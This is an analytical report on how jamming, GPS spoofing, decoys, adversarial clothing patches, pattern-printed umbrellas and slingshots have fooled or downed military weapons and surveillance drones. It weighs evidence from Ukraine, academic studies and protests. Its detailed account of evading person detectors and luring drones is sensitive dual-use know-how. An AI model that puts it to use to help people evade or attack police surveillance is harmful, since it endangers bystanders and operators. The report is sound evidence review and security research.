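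Jamming has a new use against interceptor drones, which need a link to their pilots. Russia has begun to mount jammers on some Shaheds to cut that link, with mixed results so far, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*. Russia has also built jet-powered Shaheds that fly too fast for most interceptors. Ukrainian makers responded with faster interceptors, some of which depend on the satellite service that SpaceX restricted in November.

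Jet-powered drones are already the bigger problem. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* that Ukraine shot down 77 per cent of the jets and neutralised 91 per cent of Russia's other drones in the last week of November 2026. About 255 jets got past the defences, compared with about 70 other drones, which implies that Russia launched some 1,100 jets and 800 slower drones. Fenbert (2026) reports in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* that the rate against jets had reached 80 per cent a week later. Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, told reporters that even the remaining 20 per cent was "a bloody awful situation".

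## How well have false satellite signals and decoys misled weapons?

Most Shahed drones fly to coordinates entered before launch and have no operator, so jamming a control link doesn't affect them. Shaheds navigate mainly by satellite, so Ukraine has jammed and spoofed satellite signals on a large scale. Russia has done the same against the American shells and bombs that Ukraine uses. Both armies have also used decoys.

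### How a weapon finds its way by satellite

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver compares the time in the message with the time the message arrives, and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. It needs four satellites, three to work out its position and a fourth to correct for the error in its own cheap clock. An error of a millionth of a second in one delay changes that distance by 300 metres.

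Satellite navigation signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and arrive extremely weak, so a modest transmitter on the ground can drown them out. A jammed weapon usually keeps flying on inertial navigation, in which sensors measure acceleration and turns and a computer adds them up to estimate the position, so small errors accumulate. The League of Ukrainian Canadians' *Ukraine’s latest defense against Russian missiles*, a repost of a Politico report from May 2026, puts the drift of Russian long-range weapons at about 2 kilometres for every 100 kilometres flown. At that rate, a weapon that loses its signal 50 kilometres from the target misses by about a kilometre, and one that loses it 400 kilometres away misses by about eight.

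A spoofer transmits imitation satellite signals with altered timing, which makes the receiver calculate the wrong position. If the false position is 3 kilometres east of the true one, the autopilot compensates by steering 3 kilometres too far west. Spoofing is harder than jamming because the imitation has to fool the receiver, and encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate than civilian ones. But a spoofer can choose roughly where the weapon goes, while a jammed weapon drifts.

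### How many Shaheds did Ukraine send astray?

On the night of 1 to 2 December 2024, Russia launched 110 drones at Ukraine. Ukrainian forces shot down 52, and the Air Force listed another 50, or 45 per cent, as "lost" to electronic warfare. On 2 October, the share was 22 per cent, or 23 of 105 drones. Evans, Hird and colleagues (2024) report both figures in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment*, a daily report by ISW, and say such losses rose significantly over those two months. However, the 45 per cent figure is for a single night and is not an average for the period.

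There is independent evidence that jamming had some effect. A Belarusian monitoring group counted a record 38 Shaheds entering Belarus on 24 and 25 November, though Russia had no obvious reason to send them there. Belarus scrambled jets in response.

The count itself is much weaker evidence. A "lost" drone is one that disappeared without anyone shooting it down or reporting damage, and jamming is only one possible reason. By autumn 2024 Russia was sending large numbers of unarmed decoy drones along with the Shaheds. A decoy that nobody shoots down presumably runs out of fuel and falls in a field, and would be counted in much the same way. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense forces shoot down 33 enemy drones out of 87 at night* reports that on 19 April 2025 the Air Force listed 36 drones as lost and described them all as decoys. They made up 41 per cent of the night's launches, nearly as high as the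 December figure, yet the Air Force did not claim to have sent any armed drones off course.

Decoys made up about 40 per cent of Russian launches in late 2025. If the share was the same on that December night, 44 of the 110 drones were decoys. If all 44 were among the 50 that got lost, electronic warfare stopped only six armed drones. The true number is probably higher, since Ukrainian gunners must have shot down some of the decoys, but the published figures do not allow a better estimate. The introduction of decoys could also explain part of the jump from 22 to 45 per cent.

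Regional commands had another reason to miscount drones. Pavlo Yelizarov, the Air Force's deputy commander, said that if a drone crossed a region without hitting anything, the people in charge there used to be relieved that nobody would blame them in the morning. Such drones could drop out of the statistics, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026). The Air Force now tracks how many drones enter and leave each region.

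### Better antennas

Russia responded mainly with a better antenna. An ordinary satellite antenna receives signals from all directions. A controlled reception pattern antenna (CRPA) has several elements, and comparing the signals they receive shows which direction the jamming comes from. The antenna then stops receiving from that direction but still picks up satellites in the others. More elements let it block more directions. According to The Insider's *Geraniums in bloom*, an antenna with 16 elements can resist jamming from 15 sources.

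Such antennas are expensive for a cheap drone. The Insider's reporters posed as Russian military buyers, and a Chinese seller quoted them $7,176 for a seven-channel antenna and $15,934 for a 16-channel one. The larger antenna would cost almost half as much as a $35,000 Shahed, though a factory that buys thousands may pay less. Jamming therefore costs Russia money even when the drone gets through.

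Russia also began fitting some Shaheds with cameras and modems so that an operator can correct the course in flight. An operator who can see the ground is much harder to fool with false coordinates, but the drone again has a radio link that the defender can jam or shut off. When Russia used Starlink for this link, Ukraine asked SpaceX for help, and in late January 2026 the company began blocking terminals that moved faster than about 75 to 90 kilometres an hour.

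The new equipment coincided with a rise in the share of Russian drones that got through Ukraine's defences in 2025. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group, calculates that the share of drones destroyed or lost rose from 77 to 97 per cent during 2024, then fell to 81 per cent by December 2025. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports that hits rose from 3.4 per cent of launches in January 2025 to 17.3 per cent in December. Among armed drones alone, the December rate was 29 per cent.

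Anokhin lists antennas as one of three causes, along with the cameras and a shift to targets nearer the border, and does not try to separate their effects. Russia also launched about twice as many drones in December as in January, so Ukraine's gunners had more drones to shoot at. But Night Watch, a Ukrainian electronic warfare team that jams Shaheds, thought the antennas mattered. When Trench Art (2025), a newsletter on military technology, asked the team in July 2025 whether Ukraine was losing the war on the Shaheds, its representative replied, "Yes, it is."

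Night Watch is closely involved with Lima, a Ukrainian system that jams and spoofs satellite navigation. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new air defense system convinces Russian missiles they are in Peru* reports that new Russian antennas made early versions of Lima less effective in early 2025. After several months in the laboratory, its engineers produced an upgrade that combines spoofing with signals meant to disorient the antennas. The headline puts Lima's cost at one per cent of that of Patriot, the American missile-defence system. Even if that is right, Lima only changes where a missile lands, whereas Patriot destroys it.

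The boldest claim for Lima concerns the Kinzhal, an air-launched Russian ballistic missile. The commander of Night Watch, call sign Alchemist, told the Kyiv Independent (*Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem*) that only one of 59 Kinzhals got through where his unit had set up its jamming. The count is his own, and he helped develop the system. Missile Matters' *Can Ukraine Jam Russian Ballistic Missiles?* points out that these missiles are often misleadingly described as "downed", when they still came down and most likely just missed by enough to be militarily useless. A missile that misses an airfield by a kilometre can still hit a neighbouring town.

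### What is left of it in 2026

By October 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine headlines, Ukraine's Air Force was publishing a single figure for drones and missiles "shot down/suppressed", so the share of Shaheds lost to electronic warfare in 2026 is unknown.

Judging by the other figures for 2026, Ukraine appears to rely more on physically hitting drones than it did before. By the end of winter, interceptor drones accounted for 30 per cent of the drones it destroyed, according to an Air Force colonel quoted in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026). Ukraine's success rate of about 92 per cent in May was its best since February 2025. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVII*, attributes the improvement to better coordination and interceptors.

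Welsch also reports that 25 per cent of the drones that Ukraine failed to stop in May missed their targets, compared with 2 per cent in autumn 2025. Better spoofing could explain the increase, but so could hastier production or less experienced crews. Welsch observes only that accuracy falls as Russia launches more drones. The misses amount to about 160 of the 634 drones that got through, or 2 per cent of the month's 7,503 launches. The Air Force's count of stopped drones may include many more that jamming stopped.

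Jamming may have a new role against the jet-powered Shaheds that outrun interceptors. Timofiy Yurkov, who co-founded a Ukrainian company that makes jammers, argues in UNITED24 Media's *Jet-Powered Geran-5 and Shaheds Mark a New Phase of Russia’s Air Terror* that speed is no protection, since radio waves reach a fast drone as easily as a slow one. But a faster drone spends less time in the jamming zone, so its inertial sensors have less time to drift. At 500 kilometres an hour, a drone crosses a 50-kilometre zone in six minutes, while a propeller-driven Shahed takes about a quarter of an hour. Yurkov's ideal defence would put transmitters on high-rises, phone masts and important buildings throughout every city. He concedes that this would take colossal resources, which Ukraine's government has not found even in wartime.

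### Guided shells

The Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to a set of coordinates by satellite. A confidential Ukrainian study covered nearly 3,000 of these shells, fired between December 2022 and August 2023. Their hit rate fell from 55 per cent in January 2023 to 6 per cent in August, according to Kyiv Post, which summarises a New York Times report on the study. That decline raised the number of shells needed for each hit from about two to about seventeen.

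The drop happened in 2023, but the public learned of it only in May 2024. It may be less steep than it looks. The study described the exact rate as unclear because crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and often could not see where they landed, the Sun Journal reports. But the general finding is consistent with what two artillery commanders said, which was that the Ukrainian military had stopped using the weapons because of the problem, according to The Japan Times (2024). The same research covered a ground-launched version of an American glide bomb. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* describes leaked US documents which suggest that Russian jamming also made some satellite-guided bombs dropped from aircraft miss.

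Excalibur lost more of its effectiveness than the Shahed because it has to be much more accurate. It is meant to land within about 4 metres of a target such as a single gun, so an error of 50 metres makes it no better than an ordinary shell. A Shahed can hit the wrong block of flats and still achieve what Russia seems to want from many of these attacks.

### Harm to bystanders

A weapon that misses its target still lands somewhere. The Lima developers want Russian missiles to fall in fields, and Yurkov says that early jamming can move the point of impact out of a residential area. Over a large city, a drone that drifts by a kilometre probably hits another street, where the people did not choose to take the risk.

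Jamming satellite signals also affects every other receiver within range, including those in phones, ambulances and airliners. In April 2024 Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu, in eastern Estonia, for a month after interference forced two of its aircraft to turn back. Airliners have other ways to navigate, so the passengers were in no great danger, but the airport then depended on satellite signals for landings.

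A protester who spoofed a police drone would cause the same sort of harm on a smaller scale, and would gain less. A Shahed is easy to mislead because it flies for hours, usually with nobody watching where it goes. A police drone usually flies within a few kilometres of its dock, and the operator watching its video will notice if it heads for the wrong street. Some newer models, such as the Skydio X10D, can navigate without satellites.

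### Dummies, paint and plywood

Decoys cause less harm to bystanders than false satellite signals do, at least if their owners put them in empty places, and armies have used them for far longer. In 1999, during NATO's 78-day bombing campaign over Kosovo, Serbian forces set out dummy tanks, guns and bridges. Newsweek reported a year later that US Air Force investigators, who inspected the sites on foot after the war, had found the wrecks of 14 tanks, whereas NATO had at first claimed about 120. NATO stood by a revised figure of 93 hits. The difference does not measure how well the dummies worked, because pilots flying high above broken cloud also missed real tanks, reported the same one twice, and could not check on the ground what they had hit.

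Ukraine's best-known decoys were wooden copies of American rocket launchers. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that they had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. A missile of that type costs at least hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a plywood copy costs a tiny fraction of that. The Russians had spotted the copies with drones and passed on the coordinates, so the decoys fooled people as well as sensors. A patient observer would eventually notice that a wooden launcher has no warm engine and never fires, but a real launcher drives off within minutes, so the Russians could not wait to check.

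Painted aircraft seem to have achieved much less. In 2023 Russia painted the outlines of bombers on the ground at its Engels air base, and analysts soon spotted them in commercial satellite photographs. A painted bomber is flat and gives off no engine heat. It might fool someone with one blurred image and little time, but Ukraine plans attacks on air bases well in advance.

Russia runs the largest decoy campaign on record alongside its Shahed drones. The usual model, the Gerbera, is a foam or plywood drone that looks like a Shahed and gives a similar radar echo. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that by the end of 2025 Russia was making about 2,500 decoys and 5,100 Shaheds a month. According to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025), the decoys mainly force Ukraine to use up costly air-defence weapons. Many also carry a camera and a Ukrainian SIM card, so a crew that fires at one may reveal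 its position to the Russians.

Ukraine has learned to tell armed drones from decoys, at least after an attack. Since September 2025 its officials have published an approximate number of armed drones for each attack. Telling them apart in flight is harder. Even a crew that recognised a Gerbera decoy with certainty could not safely ignore it, because some Gerberas carry a small explosive charge.

The better answer to decoys was to make each shot cheaper. The Snake Island Institute cites a batch of 281 interceptor drones that cost about $450,000 and brought down 258 Russian drones worth some $25 million, a ratio of 55 to one in Ukraine's favour. Those targets were worth nearly $100,000 each on average, so most must have been more expensive than a Shahed, and the ratio against plywood decoys would be much lower. But a decoy that draws a $1,600 interceptor instead of a missile worth millions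 wastes very little of the defender's money, though it still takes up the crew's time.

All these decoys depend on an attacker who will accept any target of the right type, such as any rocket launcher. Police are usually looking for particular people. A dummy at a window will not stop an officer from looking for the man named in a warrant, and nobody can build a copy of him that walks to work and answers his phone.

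Police also lose less than an army does when a decoy fools them. A police drone that films a mannequin wastes a few minutes of battery and can fly closer for another look, whereas an army that fires at a plywood truck loses a missile. Decoys might work somewhat better against a machine that searches for a type of object, such as tents in a closed square, but an officer can still walk over and look inside.

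## Do patterns that fool computer vision work outside the laboratory?

An adversarial patch is a pattern worn to stop software from detecting a person in an image. Researchers have made this work on video since 2019, mostly at close range and against models whose inner workings they knew. The effect weakens as the camera moves away or the wearer turns, and some defences now remove most of it. Nobody appears to have published a test on a police drone.

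A patch matters mainly for functions such as automatic following and for machines that patrol unsupervised, because it does not fool a pilot watching live video.

### How a detector decides that it has found a person

A detector is a program that draws boxes around the objects in a picture and names them. Many researchers test their patches on YOLO, a family of fast detectors that anyone can download. As Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) explain in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, YOLO's second version divides the picture into a grid, and each cell proposes five boxes. The model calculates how likely each box is to contain an object, and how likely that object is to be a person, a car or a teddy bear. It then discards boxes that score below a threshold.

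Suppose detection software draws a box around a pedestrian and gives it 0.9 for containing an object and 0.95 for that object being a person. The software multiplies the two to get a score of 0.86, and reports a person because the score is above its threshold of 0.4. If a patch lowers the first number to 0.5, the score falls to 0.48 and the software still reports a person. If the patch lowers it to 0.4, the score falls to 0.38 and the software no longer does. A patch that lowers the score without bringing it below the threshold therefore doesn't hide the pedestrian. The camera's owner chooses the threshold and can lower it to make hiding harder, but the software will then mistake more objects, such as statues and coat stands, for people.

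A pattern can change the score because the model calculates the score only from the colours of the pixels. The calculation uses millions of numbers learned from example photographs of people in ordinary clothes. Nobody has tested it on every pattern that people don't wear, and some of those patterns lower the score steeply. Someone with a copy of the model can search for such patterns by computer. An attacker without a copy has to compute the pattern on another model and hope it also works on the target.

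### The first patches and shirts

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, credits Thys and his colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium with the first physical attack on person detection. They first pasted their patch into stored photographs, where the detector found only 26 per cent of the people it had found without the patch. With a patch of random noise it found 87 per cent, so most of the loss came from the computed pattern rather than from covering part of the body.

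They also printed the patch on cardboard and filmed people holding it. They wrote that it seemed to work quite well, but gave no success rate. The patch's position mattered, and it did not work well against detectors of a very different design. They still expected that a T-shirt version could make its wearer "virtually invisible" to automatic cameras using the same detector.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested that expectation in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*. The cardboard pattern succeeded only 18 per cent of the time when printed on a shirt, because cloth wrinkles as the wearer moves. Their own shirt, which allowed for wrinkles, succeeded 74 per cent of the time on screen and 57 per cent in print. Outdoors the rate was 47 per cent, so the detector found the wearer more than half the time, even in a white-box test.

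Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, also described "catastrophic drops" in the success of earlier clothing when the camera's angle changed. They made T-shirts, skirts and dresses with a pattern on every side and reported that these fooled detectors from several directions. This solves the problem of the wearer turning around, but a drone overhead is harder to fool because it sees mostly hair and shoulders.

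### What a success rate leaves out

In published tests on screen, patterns can appear to defeat a detector completely. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), another survey, cites patches that cut the average precision of a YOLO detector from 65.7 per cent to 0.02 per cent. Average precision, the standard measure in this field, falls when a detector misses people, but also when it draws boxes in the wrong place.

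The second part of that definition can make a patch seem more effective than it is. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows pictures in which average precision drops to nearly zero although no person goes completely undetected. Sometimes the patch breaks one large box into several small ones, and sometimes it shrinks the box to the upper half of the body. If the new box overlaps too little with the correct one, the usual scoring counts the person as missed. A car would still brake for a pedestrian who was only partly detected, and a drone could presumably still follow one.

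Cao and colleagues therefore count a person as hidden only if no detection box touches them. They computed a patch using one older detector and tested it on screen against seven others. It completely hid at least one person in 31 to 56 per cent of the pictures, depending on the detector. Even this rule is lenient, because a picture with ten pedestrians counts as a success if only one of them is hidden.

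A success rate also doesn't show how long a pattern keeps its wearer hidden, which matters because enforcement cameras mostly record video. Suppose a pattern hides its wearer in 70 per cent of frames, which is better than Xu and colleagues' printed shirt. If each frame were independent, the wearer would have about a 3 per cent chance (0.7 to the power of ten) of staying hidden for ten frames in a row, which is less than half a second of video at 25 frames a second.

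Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames show almost the same pose, light and folds in the cloth. A pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. If all ten frames were identical, the chance of staying hidden would be the full 70 per cent. For a short clip, the true chance is between that and the figure for independent frames, and probably nearer 70 per cent. Over several minutes, though, the wearer turns, sits down or walks out of the shade, and each change gives the detector a new, roughly independent chance to spot them.

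A wearer can therefore expect to be hidden for some stretches and visible for others. One visible moment defeats the disguise if the system raises an alarm after a single detection. The disguise works better against systems that wait for several detections in a row to avoid false alarms.

More cameras make hiding harder. If a pattern works 57 per cent of the time against each of two cameras viewing from different directions, and the results are independent, it works against both at once only 32 per cent of the time. Thermal cameras form images from the heat that objects give off, which ordinary ink hardly changes, so a person in a printed shirt still shows up as a warm body. Researchers have attacked thermal detectors too, but someone facing both kinds of camera has to defeat both at once.

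### Recent tests with printed patches

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu et al., April 2026) reported that a detector failed to find volunteers who wore printed patches during normal activities in offices and corridors, though it found them accurately without the patches. In a further 180 trials, 20 for each combination of three distances and three angles, the patch worked best when the wearer faced the camera and somewhat less well at 30 degrees to either side.

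The three distances were 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. Yan and colleagues call 1.5 metres typical of far-range surveillance, which is hard to accept. At that distance the camera is within or just beyond arm's reach, and the patch fills a large part of the picture. A street camera is usually several metres up a pole, and a drone is farther away still. The result is good evidence about cameras in doorbells or turnstiles, but provides very little about those watching a public square.

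Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested patches at somewhat more realistic distances in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They printed 30 patches and took 540 frames of them with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from many angles and at five light levels. Average precision in detecting people rose from 60 per cent close up to 85 per cent at 9 metres, which means the patches lost much of their effect with distance. Brighter light also weakened them.

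A patch works less well at a distance because the camera records less of the detail it depends on. At 50 metres, a patch covers about 3 per cent as many pixels as it does at 9 metres through the same lens. A drone with a zoom lens would record the detail again, so the patch might regain some of its effect on the software, but the operator would also get a close-up of the person wearing the patch.

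### Patterns seen from the air

Most tests from above use cars, which are larger than people and have flat roofs. These tests are the nearest public evidence of how a drone's software would respond to a printed pattern, and their results conflict to some extent.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, June 2026) reports the more favourable result for patches. It covers more than 7,000 video frames of three cars, filmed from about 40 metres up beside a street and 60 metres above a car park. The patch arrangement that worked best on screen cut the detector's score by 86 per cent. When printed, it cut the score by 57 per cent in one test and 25 per cent in another.

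A second arrangement worked less well than the first on screen but better in print. It left 20 to 34 per cent of the normal score beside the street, and 21 to 75 per cent above the car park. Those are large effects for paper and ink at such heights, but they come from a white-box attack on a single detector from 2018, with a sheet that covered much of the car's roof. The table of printed results also credits a 2022 study by other researchers, so this part of the evidence may be older than its date suggests. A car is hidden only when its score falls below the detection threshold, which a lower average score does not guarantee.

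In September 2026, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera reported in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* that printed decals had almost no effect on a detector. They stuck the decals on two model cars and photographed each pose with and without the decal, at distances that corresponded to real flying heights. In the 21 pairs within the range they had simulated, the detector found the car every time. One decal fooled the detector at a closer distance, outside that range.

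The true success rate could be above zero even though all 21 attempts failed. Shrestha and colleagues give 13.3 per cent as an upper bound, because at that rate 21 failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty (0.867²¹ ≈ 0.05). Their simulation had predicted about 12 per cent, which is below that bound, so the experiment was too small to tell whether printing had destroyed the effect or the effect had been small all along.

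The simulations are more informative about height. Against a model that the team knew completely, a decal succeeded 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres but only 4 per cent of the time from 50 to 63 metres. It also worked less well at an angle, succeeding 29 per cent of the time when the camera was almost directly overhead and never beyond 60 degrees from the vertical. A drone approaching a car from the side would therefore detect it before passing overhead.

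Shrestha and colleagues also tested cars carrying an object of the same size without a computed pattern. For detectors, this accounted for between half and nine tenths of the apparent success, because anything stuck on a roof hides part of it. A study that reports a success rate without this comparison may mostly be measuring the effect of covering the roof.

When the researchers computed a separate pattern for each of 24 images, every pattern worked on its own image. A single printable pattern for all vehicles and heights worked on 10 of the 24. Only the second result is relevant to people on the street, because they can't wear a new pattern for each frame of a police video.

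### Defences that remove the effect

Camera owners can add software that looks for patches and erases them before the detector runs. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 such defences on 94,000 pictures, using patches computed with full knowledge of each detector, the worst case for the defender. The average precision for detecting people was 31 per cent with no defence and 77 per cent with the best one. Two other defences came within a percentage point of the best.

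One of the three best defences took about 30 seconds per picture, which is too slow for live video. The most effective one took about 70 milliseconds, fast enough for about 14 pictures a second.

In the test with 540 photographs, two defences effectively removed the printed patches. Both are slower, processing roughly one and two pictures a second, which would be too slow for a self-driving car but fast enough for a drone hovering over a crowd. The slow defence that had worked well on screen did poorly in print because it tended to misidentify people as patches and erase them too.

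An attacker who knows which defence is running can compute a new patch to get past it, but Zheng and colleagues found that this worked well against some defences and hardly at all against others. Among the patches they compared, those that look like ordinary pictures were harder to catch but hid fewer people even when no defence was running. Without a defence, the detector's average precision was still above 70 per cent against these patches, compared with about 34 per cent against the patch from Leuven.

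Retraining also improves defences. When Zheng and colleagues retrained one of them on a larger collection of patches, average precision with a T-shirt pattern that was not in the collection rose from 50 to 71 per cent. A camera's owner can install such an update overnight, leaving people who bought the shirt in need of a new one.

### An umbrella that pulls drones closer

Another kind of attack makes a drone misjudge distance instead of hiding the person from it. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), presented at a security conference in February 2026, did this to person-following drones with patterned umbrellas.

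Many consumer drones can follow a person whom the owner marks on the screen. The software draws a box around that person and finds them again in each new frame. In the most common design, the drone judges distance by the size of the box. If the box gets smaller, the software registers this as the person moving away, and the drone flies closer until the box is back to its old size. The umbrella makes the box shrink while its holder stands still, so the drone keeps approaching until somebody can catch it in a net or it crashes.

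Xie and colleagues achieved their headline success rate of 100 per cent with a drone they had built themselves and tracking models they knew completely. For safety, the drone never took off. Instead, a person carried it towards the umbrella for as long as the box was too small. The place and the person under the umbrella were the same as in the videos the team had used to compute the pattern.

A trial succeeded if the drone ended up within 9 metres, close enough to catch with a net. The trials started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres, so if these were a metre apart, four of the seven started within 9 metres already. Drawing the drone to within half a metre was much harder. The umbrellas the team designed for a continuous approach did this every time with the two models they tried, and the simpler umbrellas never did.

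Results on recorded video were more modest. Xie and colleagues scored each frame against criteria ranging from lenient to strict and averaged the results. The average was 54 per cent for familiar people in familiar places and 34 per cent when both the person and the place were new. These scores don't measure how often flights succeeded, and the team argues that a middling score can be enough to draw a drone in. A pattern computed for one tracking model transferred poorly to the others, scoring only 4 or 13 per cent, depending on the version.

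It is therefore surprising that all three consumer drones in the study were affected. The team flew each drone ten times and did not know how the drones' software worked.

| Drone | Distance at the start | Came within 9 metres | Came within 6 metres | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | 6 of 10 flights | 3 of 10 | None |
| DJI Neo | About 2 metres | Already closer | Already closer | 6 of 10 |
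| HoverAir X1 | About 2 metres | Already closer | Already closer | 8 of 10 |

With only ten flights, six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. Only one of the team's umbrella patterns worked on the consumer drones, and the two models that crashed started out hovering about 2 metres from the umbrella. The DJI Mini never crashed, perhaps because its software checks the tracking result in ways the lighter drones' software does not. Still, the attack worked outdoors on unmodified, shop-bought drones, which is closer to field conditions than any other test of a computed pattern described here.

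Existing defences did not help much. One program that checks for implausible tracking flagged 61 per cent of the basic attacks, but only 3 per cent after the team adapted the pattern to evade it. Another flagged 52 per cent of the adapted attacks, but also wrongly flagged 66 per cent of ordinary umbrellas.

Xie and colleagues mention that American police use drones that track people. *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones*, an article by Bell from their university, presents the result as a warning to law enforcement and quotes Xie as saying that the use of autonomous drones in such settings "should be reconsidered". But the team did not test any police drones. It concentrated on drones that follow from within 20 metres, and a police drone can watch from much farther away. A police pilot could also take over the controls if they saw the drone descending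 towards an umbrella. The attack would matter more if one officer were supervising several drones and looking at another screen.

The method also relies partly on surprise. In a survey of 200 Americans, 79 per cent saw nothing odd about an umbrella on a dry day, and only 6 per cent found the pattern suspicious. Police pilots who had heard of the attack would presumably notice it sooner. Catching or crashing a drone is also riskier than hiding from one. In one test flight, the DJI Mini flew towards the umbrella at about 20 kilometres an hour, and in a crowd it might have hit someone else.

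### Disguises without computation

The best-known case of people evading a robot in the open is a test with US Marines, described by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days teaching a robot's software to detect Marines walking around it. Then they challenged eight Marines to start 300 metres away and touch the robot without being detected. All eight succeeded, and none used a computed pattern. Two somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

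The Marines knew nothing about how the model worked. They just guessed correctly that software trained on walking people would fail to detect people who didn't look like they were walking. Their trick is therefore far easier to use than an adversarial patch, which takes a computer, some expertise and preferably a copy of the model.

The story is thin evidence. Scharre heard it from a DARPA official, and it involves eight people on one day and a system trained for less than a week. The engineers could have added somersaults and boxes to the training pictures the following week. A human guard would have immediately noticed people giggling inside a cardboard box. The method also suits a short dash better than a demonstration, since few people could keep somersaulting for an afternoon.

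Simple coverings work best against software that needs a particular detail. Where the law permits masks, an ordinary one protects against face recognition more reliably than any printed pattern, because it hides the features the program needs to make a match. A mask does nothing against software that detects human figures.

### Do stronger models see more reliably?

Among the fast detectors that run on cameras and drones, newer models have a mixed record of resisting patches. Yan and colleagues computed patches against eight detectors and tested each patch, on screen, on the detector it was made for. A model from 2024 kept only 7 per cent of its average precision, while the most resistant design, from 2015, kept 28 per cent. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, average precision under attack ranged from under 5 per cent for one undefended detector to 65 per cent for another. Developers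 have mostly improved speed and accuracy on ordinary pictures, which does not automatically make a detector resistant to patches.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 large general models, which can answer questions about a picture, on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of the question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the errors, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

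Both tests consist of cases chosen to be difficult. Kelly and colleagues built theirs from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the error rate on everyday pictures should be lower. Neither test measures resistance to adversarial patches. A model that can describe a whole scene would probably include a cardboard box with feet in its description, while a simple person detector might miss it. Such models are slower and more expensive to run, but an authority could use one to check a few frames a minute while a small detector handles the rest.

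The remaining errors are a serious problem for anyone the software misidentifies, but they are little use to someone trying to hide, who cannot know in advance which frames the software will get wrong.

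## Have crowds stopped drones that were used against them?

Protesters facing police drones have mostly attacked the aircraft rather than its software. This takes no knowledge of the drone's radio link or vision model, and a stone damages a self-flying drone as much as a piloted one.

Crowds in Gaza in 2018, India in 2024 and Albania in 2026 brought drones down or drove them off, or said they did. Police and soldiers on the ground carried on anyway, and none of the three protests has achieved its aim.

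### The Gaza border protests of 2018

On 30 March 2018, an estimated 30,000 Palestinians gathered near the fence between Gaza and Israel for the first day of the Great March of Return. This series of Friday protests opposed Israel's blockade of Gaza and demanded the right of Palestinian refugees to return to land in what is now Israel. Israel's Border Police dropped tear gas on the crowd from drones. A spokesman later confirmed this and called it one of the first operational uses of the technology, according to CTech's *Israel Used Drones to Drop Tear Gas on Gaza Protesters* (2018). A Lebanese television channel had aired footage in mid-March that seemed to show the same thing, but the police did not confirm it at the time.

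A tear-gas drone is typically a large civilian drone that drops gas grenades over a spot its operator chooses. Bellingcat's *First ISIS, then Iraq, now Israel*, a study of photographs and videos from Gaza, found that the most common type held up to 12 small grenades. A reporter for the news agency AFP saw a drone drop about ten canisters, probably close to a full load, from a height of 10 to 20 metres.

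A drone with twelve grenades carries fewer than the 30 that a launcher on an Israeli army vehicle can fire at once. But the launcher's range is limited, while a drone can carry gas several kilometres and drop it fairly accurately. Bellingcat describes drones that dropped gas on journalists and activists well behind the front of the crowd, and a video in which one drops a grenade onto a tent.

Israel also used small drones against burning kites, which Gazans flew over the fence to set fire to Israeli fields. Soldiers flew racing drones into the kites' lines to bring them down. On 4 May, the sixth Friday, protesters with slingshots brought down two drones, a Phantom 3, which is a simple camera drone, and a more advanced Matrice. According to Ynet's *Gaza border rioters take down 2 IDF drones*, which reported the incident, they were easy targets because they were hovering fairly low to knock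 down kites.

The army acknowledged that two drones on filming missions "fell in the Gaza Strip" but did not say how, according to The New York Times' *Flaming Kites From Gaza Thwarted by Unfavorable Israeli Winds* (2018). The Jerusalem Post's *Dozens try to breach fence during sixth consecutive week of Gaza protests* (2018) reports that the army was still examining the crashes. *Tennis Rackets and Kites* (2018), by the student journalist Bueno, conflicts with these accounts, citing Reuters as saying that the army confirmed that slingshots brought the drones down. The protesters published a video of one drone coming down, and a press photo shows a man aiming a slingshot at a drone hovering nearby. A slingshot therefore very plausibly brought down at least one of the two drones, but the evidence that one brought down the other is mainly the protesters' own claim.

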